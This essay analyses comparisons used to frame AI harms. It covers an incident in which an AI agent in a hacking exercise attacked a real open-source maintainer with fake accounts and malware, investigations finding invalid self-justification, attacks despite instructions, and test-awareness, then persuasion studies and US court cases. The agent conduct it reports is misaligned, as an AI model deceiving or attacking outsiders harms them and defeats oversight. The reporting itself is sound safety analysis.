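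The July incident fits that kind of explanation better than it fits humanlike drives. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the attack in a simulation from the model's summary of its work so far. They edited the summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

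The model's answers were considerably better than its behavior. Anyone who inferred its drives from those answers would have thought it had scruples, which is arguably a worse mistake than thinking it malicious.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe their finding as a form of "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology that they use for a pattern in the output. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every kind that appeared in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They think the bias is probably towards completing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes a related hypothesis from Anthropic, that the model's notes and earlier actions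 gave it "momentum" by implying that somebody had approved its course of action. AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of its secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. An agent with a humanlike wish for freedom might have tried, but a single exercise is weak evidence that the agents have no such wish.

Experts disagree about how to describe such behaviour. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that saying an AI has gone "rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more struck that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised, even though the developers have billions of dollars at stake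 in preventing it. Mitchell is right about the permissive setup, but AISI had asked the model to hack AISI's own simulated network, not to carry out a campaign of deception against a stranger. One can accept Hobbhahn's point without believing that the model wanted anything for itself.

### Language as the basis of institutions

Harari's argument, which he made in several essays and talks in 2023, is more ambitious:

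1. Money, law, religion and nations exist because people share stories and agreements, which they make in language.
2. Whoever masters language can therefore reshape these institutions.
3. AI has mastered language.
4. Therefore AI threatens them.

Harari adds that the threat requires neither consciousness nor a body, so most of the objections about meaning and experience don't apply to his argument. It does assume a likeness of product, meaning that the text is as good as what people write, and a likeness of role, meaning that people respond to it as they respond to one another. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and researchers have tested part of it by measuring how much models can change people's minds.

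In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

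In the experiments, telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points to the effect of a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

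Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points. This seems to conflict with a well-known experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) involving 900 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time in that experiment when it had such information, and that its odds of persuading were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a person without it. These look like two findings but are the same one, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

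1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

The comparison also replaces a person with a model at the same time as it adds the information, so we can't tell from the figure how much the information contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without it, in a far larger sample. Their result counts against the fear that a machine will find each person's weak spot, at least in a nine-minute chat. The result could be different for a companion app that someone has confided in for a year.

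A later series of experiments compared AI systems with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Some returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

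| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The last row matters most for Harari's argument. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That lead came from putting far more information in front of someone in the same number of turns, not from finding words that people can't resist.

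In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, so its advantage extends beyond survey answers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models changed views on immigration more than a human advocate did (0.203 against 0.135 on its scale). That comparison is less informative, because the human appeared in a video of a minute or less and couldn't respond to viewers.

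These effects are large for a short conversation, but they fall well short of reshaping money or law. The participants had agreed to take part, and in an election the other side can use the same models. Institutions also consist of more than language. A well-drafted statute has no force if its author has no seat in the legislature, and a perfect description of a banknote can't be spent. J. L. Austin similarly observed that a passer-by can't christen a ship, whatever words they use. Mastery of language gives a system influence over institutions only where someone in authority signs what it drafts, or where the institution depends on writing being slow and expensive.

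Many procedures treat writing as evidence of effort. Officials running a public consultation assume that a thousand letters took a thousand people some trouble, and employers used to be able to assume that a careful application meant a serious applicant. Harari's argument is more convincing if its third premise is that AI has made competent language easy to produce. The danger is then to certain procedures, which officials can identify and change, and not to civilisation's whole foundation at once.

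### "It doesn't really use language"

The argument that fears of catastrophe are misplaced can be written like this:

1. Language models don't use language as people do.
2. A system could cause a catastrophe only if it used language, or acted, as people do.
3. Therefore fears of catastrophe from language models are misplaced.

Birhane and McGann defend the first premise at length, but they dismiss catastrophe only in part of a footnote, where they mention "spurious concerns about existential risks to human civilisation". The footnote is mainly about a risk they take seriously. Until now, coherent speech has been a good sign that we owe the speaker some consideration, and they fear that people who get used to disregarding talking machines will treat one another worse. They don't say that concerns about existential risk are spurious because models lack language, so it would be unfair to attribute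 the argument above to them without qualification. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a more explicit version in 2023, based on life rather than language. He argued that AI has no goals and won't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive.

Both versions depend on the second premise, which infers a difference in effects from a difference in process. Birhane and McGann's comparison with flight counts against this premise. They write that model output is not the same phenomenon as human language, just as an Airbus is not a guide to how hummingbirds fly. But an Airbus can do harm that a hummingbird cannot, such as crashing into a town. In the same footnote, they extend the comparison to the pollution of ecosystems, a harm that aircraft cause without flying as birds do.

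*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) also provides direct evidence that a different process can produce the same effect. Human persuaders and OpenAI's model o3 tried to persuade someone, sometimes knowing what the person cared about and sometimes having to find out. When they knew, o3 succeeded 94 per cent of the time and people 54 per cent. When they had to find out, the figures were 43 and 37 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. The model seems to have persuaded people despite lacking much of the skill of working out what is in another person's mind. The gap between o3's two scores is less reliable, since it depends on which participants the researchers exclude.

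None of this makes catastrophe likely. Getting from a failed attack on one software project to the end of civilisation takes further premises about how capable models will become, what people will connect them to and whether safeguards will fail together. Someone can reject those premises and agree with Birhane and McGann that the fears are overblown. The reasons for rejecting them would have to come from computer security, biology or politics, because a theory of what language is has very little bearing on them.

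### Access, reliability and scale

If harm doesn't depend on whether a system speaks, it depends on more ordinary things, such as what the system's output can reach. The agent that contacted the maintainer in July couldn't have done so without an internet connection, even with the same weights and instructions. AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

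Reliability and scale work together. If a system makes n attempts at something and each has a probability p of leading to harm, the expected number of harmful outcomes is

n × p

Suppose that a false invoice fools one clinic in a thousand. A swindler who writes 20 a day will succeed about once in 50 days, but one who uses a model to send 20,000 a day will succeed about 20 times daily. The low success rate hardly matters because failed invoices cost the swindler almost nothing. Now suppose that a booking system uses a model to make 20,000 appointments a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, which also causes about 20 problems daily. A more reliable model would make fewer booking errors, but its false invoices would fool more clinics. Whether a model is reliable enough to be dangerous therefore depends on its use, and people who offer reassurance by pointing out how often models fail usually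 have only one of these cases in mind.

This way of thinking also suggests remedies that the comparison with speech obscures. The persuasion experiments suggest that slowing a chatbot down and shortening its replies could remove its advantage over a trained debater without changing its honesty, understanding or intentions. Few users would welcome these limits in a general assistant, and a propagandist running their own model would ignore them. They might still suit a fundraising line or a political party's chatbot.

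What happens inside a model still matters. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the one in July. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. All the models had the same access, so the difference came from the models themselves. But the newer Anthropic models were also much better at recognising that their conduct was being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. GPT-6 Astra, which attempted an attack in 32 per cent of runs, might behave better with real tool results, because it usually stated in its reasoning that the ones it received were fake. Predicting what a model will do in a hospital or a bank requires knowing what process led it to behave well in the test, though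 that process can be explained without reference to people.

### How a comparison selects a remedy

Officials responding to an incident usually start with something the system resembles, rather than with probabilities, and the resemblance suggests what to do. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas (2023) collected 55 comparisons people have used for AI, from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons, and traced how such comparisons influence a technology at every stage from research funding to court rulings.

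In an example from Maas that is close to the present subject, Soviet campaigns in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and the official view became that computers were tools to think with, not thinking machines. Soviet computing continued because the state and the military valued it, but researchers turned to managing large systems instead of pursuing humanlike thought. The United States, by contrast, later spent a billion dollars on a programme to build "machines that think".

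The July incident shows the same thing on a smaller scale, since people can describe it in at least three ways.

| If the model is like | The incident was | The remedy it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dishonest employee | A breach of trust | Better training and closer supervision |
| A faulty product | A defect | Tests before release, recalls and liability |
| A power tool | Careless use | Rules about who may use it, and where |

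Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes Anthropic's verdict of "a serious failure of alignment". That verdict belongs mostly in the first row, and Mitchell's remark belongs in the last. In practice the organisations didn't choose a single row. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes that summer's incidents to poor operational security as well as to the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Maas has reservations about the product comparison in particular, because product safety law deals badly with risks that arise while a system is still in development, and with effects on people's rights that are hard to describe as consumer injuries.

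According to *AI … Minding Our Language*, a post by the education researcher Neil Selwyn on Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Mitchell argued in a 2024 essay in *Science* that much of the field's vocabulary, including "learning" and "neural network", presents AI as a mind. Mitchell argues that the more people accept this, the more comfortable they become with giving software a human's rights and responsibilities, and that organisations come to think it acceptable to replace counsellors with chatbots. Mitchell wants metaphors that describe AI as computation that simulates particular tasks.

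The worry is reasonable, but the vocabulary may get too much of the blame. A clinic that replaces its counsellors may simply want to save their salaries, and in the experiments on wording, changing the verbs in news articles made little detectable difference to what readers believed. Maas points out that in the famous study that called crime a "beast" or a "virus", most people who read "virus" still favoured law-and-order policies, so the comparison changed only the size of the majority. Mitchell's preferred description also has a drawback. Someone who thinks of Mythos 5 only as a simulation of particular tasks will be slow to expect it to look for another route through a stranger's inbox when the permitted routes are closed.

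Policy could not easily do without comparisons either, and Maas doubts that it could do so at all. Judges routinely reason by analogy, and extending an existing rule to a new case is quicker and cheaper than writing a new one, especially if the rule is a treaty that dozens of governments would have to renegotiate. A legal definition of "AI" that avoids every metaphor still determines which systems a law covers. New metaphors also keep appearing. Mitchell discussed seven common ones on the podcast Many Minds (2026), including a crowd, a mirror and an alien intelligence.

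Maas suggests that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when somebody uses a metaphor to draw attention to a problem, but an argument based on a metaphor can be wrong. For example, "a model is a speaker, so the only danger is that people will believe it" is wrong wherever a program carries out the model's output. Lawmakers can avoid this error by using several comparisons, each for the part of the system it fits. They could regulate a chatbot's sales talk as advertising and treat its access to a payment system like a contractor's keys to a building.

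## How courts have used the comparisons with speech and with learning to write

Unlike lawmakers, who can choose a comparison to suit a problem, judges have to rule on the ones that the parties bring them. In the United States, AI companies have compared chatbot output with speech, hoping that the First Amendment will defeat claims that the output caused harm. When authors have sued over the copying of their books, the companies have compared training a model with teaching a person to write.

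### Whose speech it would be

A free-speech defence must identify whose right is at stake: the chatbot's, the company's that built it or the reader's. Hardly anyone argues that the chatbot itself has a right to free speech. When a federal judge in Florida had to consider the question in 2025, she dealt with it in a footnote citing a 1983 appeal about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to buying a business licence. The appeals court had declined to consider a claim that the city violated Blackie's right to free speech, because a cat isn't a person.

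The company has a better claim to First Amendment protection because it chooses the training text, decides which replies to reward, and sets how readily the chatbot jokes or disagrees. The Supreme Court has protected similar choices by newspaper editors, parade organisers and social media platforms.

Readers have a separate claim, because their right to receive information doesn't depend on the sender having rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm they wanted foreign political propaganda before the post office would deliver it. In *AI and the First Amendment*, the lawyer Corbin Barthold (2026) bases the case for protecting chatbot output mainly on this right. At a Washington panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Barthold added the example of Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he has no First Amendment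 rights.

The example shows that speech can be protected even when the speaker has no rights. But Aristotle and the foreign propagandists were people expressing ideas, so the older cases don't settle whether there can be speech without a speaker.

### The ruling in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first cases to raise the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional roles. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the whole suit, arguing that the output was speech and that users had a right to receive it.

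In a ruling on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, and compared it to a beer vendor who had challenged a law against selling to young men. The comparison is a little awkward because the vendor's customers wanted the beer, whereas this suit was about harm to a customer. Other users, though, did want to keep the app as it was.

Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". The company had relied on analogies with characters in video games and people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. She objected that the company had to show how chatbots resemble these things, and had shown only that they do. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. The company needed to explain why that reason also applies to words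 that a language model puts together. Paul Bartha requires any analogy to be relevant in this way, and Conway was right to require it here.

Her next step is less convincing. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered platforms that use software to remove posts. If the owner writes a rule against a certain message, the software carries out the owner's choice. If the owner asks an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and a language model decides what that means, perhaps no person has chosen to exclude anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case. But Barrett was asking whether the platform's owner had expressed something, while the defence before Conway rested on the rights of users, who may have a right to read a sentence even if the company expressed nothing in it.

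The ruling only let the suit continue. It didn't decide that chatbot output lacks protection, and no other court has to follow it. Conway also held that the app was a product, so product liability law applied to its defects, such as the failure to check ages, but not to ideas expressed in it. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), complaining that the analysis ignored the "full array of rights-holders". The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had decided whether chatbot output is protected. That July, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted that courts had yet to give definitive guidance.

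### The suits against OpenAI

The next cases concern ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

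OpenAI replied, in a statement printed in FOX 35's *ChatGPT lawsuit*, that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find on the internet and didn't encourage violence. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The widow answers that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed another federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

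These suits combine two complaints that call for different comparisons. The first is about ChatGPT's answers and treats it as a speaker. OpenAI's position here is fairly strong, because a librarian who says when a building is busy has normally done nothing wrong. The complaint about the missing alert instead treats ChatGPT as a listener. California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist may have a duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens. That duty depends on a professional relationship and on the therapist recognising the danger. For OpenAI, the corresponding facts would be what its monitoring software could detect and what the company did with the results. A court can examine both without deciding whether ChatGPT understood anything.

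Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. His claims are deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and he is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

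On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued, putting similar claims before nine state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. That charge largely avoids the question in *Garcia*, because OpenAI's statements about its product are plainly its own speech and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The states also cite the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency, whereas Character Technologies had offered resemblance to a human speaker as a reason for protection.

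### How far protection should reach

Barthold's main argument is that if courts denied protection, a state could order chatbots to avoid discussing a war, or to go silent whenever a question embarrassed the people in power. The law professor Jane Bambauer makes a similar point in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, on Libertarian Guide, where she says Florida obviously couldn't ban ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor.

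This is a good reason to reject the view that output has no First Amendment protection. It is a weaker reason to stop a bereaved family from suing, because a court could bar the government from favouring one viewpoint and still allow negligence claims. Barthold replies that calling a model a product changes nothing, since books and films are products too. That is true when the complaint is about a book's message, but a bookshop would not use the First Amendment as a defence if its shelves fell on a customer.

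Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejects both extremes. On the NetCaucus panel, she agreed that government control of information and viewpoints is the greatest danger here. But she thinks much of what developers do when they build a chatbot isn't expressive, and that the hard part will be separating the expressive parts from the rest. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the speech interests are clear and belong mainly to users. She adds that the First Amendment has never been absolute, and that courts will have to decide whether the maker of a model, the business that deploys it or the designer of its safety policies should be held responsible for a harm.

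TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, took the opposite position from Barthold in a brief in *Garcia*. It argued that output isn't speech because it lacks human intent, and that the First Amendment should follow copyright law, which doesn't protect works without a human author. The parallel with copyright is weak. Copyright exists to reward authors, so it makes sense to require one. But the First Amendment limits what the government may suppress, and a government can have bad reasons for suppressing text that nobody wrote.

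The table applies these views to two kinds of suit, which takes them further than their holders did.

| View | Suit over what a chatbot output | Suit over age checks, alerts and similar functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is protected speech (Barthold) | Must pass the strict tests that apply to books | Doubtful if the function limits what people can read |
| Some design is expressive, much isn't (Iorio) | Depends on the choice behind the output | Can usually go ahead |
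| Users have speech rights, with limits (Ruane) | Possible in some cases, against whoever is responsible | Possible on the same basis |
| Output isn't speech (TLPC) | Ordinary law of negligence and products | Ordinary law of negligence and products |

Courts designed the strict tests in the first row for people, and the tests may not work for models. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating a crime only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. If a model's output isn't directed to any end, and no employee knew of the conversation, the output might never meet the test. A company could then escape liability for words that a person would be convicted for. Courts could avoid this by asking what the company knew or should have prevented, but they would then be treating the output differently from a person's speech.

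A chatbot's humanlike manner is hard to classify as either design or expression. Conway listed it among the design choices, along with the missing age checks. Barthold counts a chatbot's sense of humour, and how strongly it contradicts a user, as expressive decisions. One way to test a claim is to ask whether the plaintiff could state it without objecting to any of the chatbot's words. A claim about missing age checks passes easily, but a claim that a chatbot should not declare love to a child does not. A legislature may still have a strong enough reason to restrict such declarations, even if they are speech.

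Outputs that act as commands are easier cases. Ruane asks what the First Amendment could have to do with an AI agent that buys the wrong airline ticket, and Barthold agrees that agents complicate matters. If a clinic's chatbot mistakenly cancels a patient's appointment, the patient would be complaining about the cancellation, and it would be odd for the clinic to defend that as an idea the patient had a right to receive.

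### False statements that nobody meant

In defamation suits the positions are almost reversed, because the person suing needs the output to count as a statement. Liability depends on what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean and how careful the publisher was, even if philosophers deny that a model can assert anything.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly summarized a lawsuit for a journalist as accusing Walters of embezzlement. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI argued, among other things, that it hadn't published anything, because ChatGPT was "a private drafting tool" and users were responsible for what they made with it. The Georgia court initially refused to dismiss the case, but *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason gave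 judgment for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's ruling. She found that the journalist couldn't reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was false. She also found no negligence by OpenAI.

One of Barthold's arguments is that people have a right to use tools for speech, as newspapers have a right to ink and paper. Describing ChatGPT as a drafting tool fits that argument, but it fits less well with a claim that the company is expressing itself through the output. A company that called a sentence its own protected expression to resist government restrictions would have trouble arguing that the same sentence was only the user's private draft if it injured somebody.

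A public figure in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Since a model's state of mind is disputed, it is more natural to examine the company's conduct, such as whether it left a false output uncorrected after a complaint. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a "sensational" theory of malice in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, in which a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". If that means using the chatbot's output as evidence of what Google knew, a court should be wary. Models can describe even their own arithmetic wrongly, and a chatbot's statement about what executives knew could be as baseless as the original libel.

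### Teaching schoolchildren to write

The copyright cases are about the material used to train a model. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in California applied these factors to training language models, in rulings two days apart.

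In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors suing the company feared a flood of competing books, and he replied that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law isn't meant to protect authors from that sort of competition.

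Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He wrote that, in its effect on the market, teaching children to write is "not remotely like using books to create a product" with which one person can generate countless competing works. He called it an "inapt analogy" and thought it had led Alsup to brush aside the most important of the four fair use factors.

To illustrate Chhabria's point about scale, suppose a teacher uses a novel with 30 pupils a year for 20 years, and one pupil in 200 becomes a novelist who publishes ten books. The lessons would lead to 30 novels over several decades, while someone with a model that drafts a novel in an hour could produce 30 in a week.

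Whether this difference breaks the analogy depends on why the law ignores competition from former schoolchildren. Bartha's test requires this connection, and the judges understand it differently. Alsup reasons that copyright covers an author's expression and not the skills or ideas that a reader takes from it. If so, the number of new books is irrelevant, and a prodigy who read a whole library and then wrote a thousand original novels a day would owe the earlier novelists nothing. On Chhabria's account, the law ignores the effect of teaching children because it is too small to matter, and the effect of a model is not.

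The example of the prodigy shows what is wrong with Alsup's comparison, although it also seems to support him. She only read the books, and copyright law doesn't restrict reading, so a court would never consider her effect on the market. A company that trains a model makes copies, so it needs the defence of fair use, which requires the judge to consider the market. The comparison with her therefore can't show how to apply the market factor. Alsup can still argue that the only market effects that count are those that come from copied expression, but that is a question about how to read the statute, and the resemblance to schoolchildren doesn't help to answer it.

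The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison in a May 2025 report, before either ruling. It pointed out that people can't excuse all copying by saying they did it to learn. A student may borrow a library's books but may not copy the entire library. It added that people remember what they read imperfectly, while training uses perfect copies and yields a system that can write at superhuman speed. The point about memory is only half right, because a trained model doesn't retain most of its training text word for word either. In Chhabria's case, experts couldn't get Meta's model to output more than 50 words in a row from the authors' books. The point about speed supports Chhabria's view, which the Office shared, that a flood of competing works could count as harm to the market.

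The comparison affected the results less than the judges' exchange suggests. Chhabria rejected it and still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that the model's output would hurt their sales. He stressed that his ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful. He also expected the harm to vary between books, so that a celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson might sell as well as ever while lesser-known ones lost readers. Alsup accepted the comparison and held that training was fair use, but also that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books. On that point he treated the company as he would a human reader, who has to obtain a book lawfully before learning from it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so no appeals court reviewed his comparison with schoolchildren.

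The next major ruling may come in the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI. The federal government has sided with OpenAI on training (Free Speech Center, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a decision on fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Several of the briefs OpenAI quotes argue against "market dilution", the theory that competing works can harm a market even when they copy nothing. If the court rejects that theory, Chhabria's point about scale will carry little weight there, even if a model barely resembles a child.
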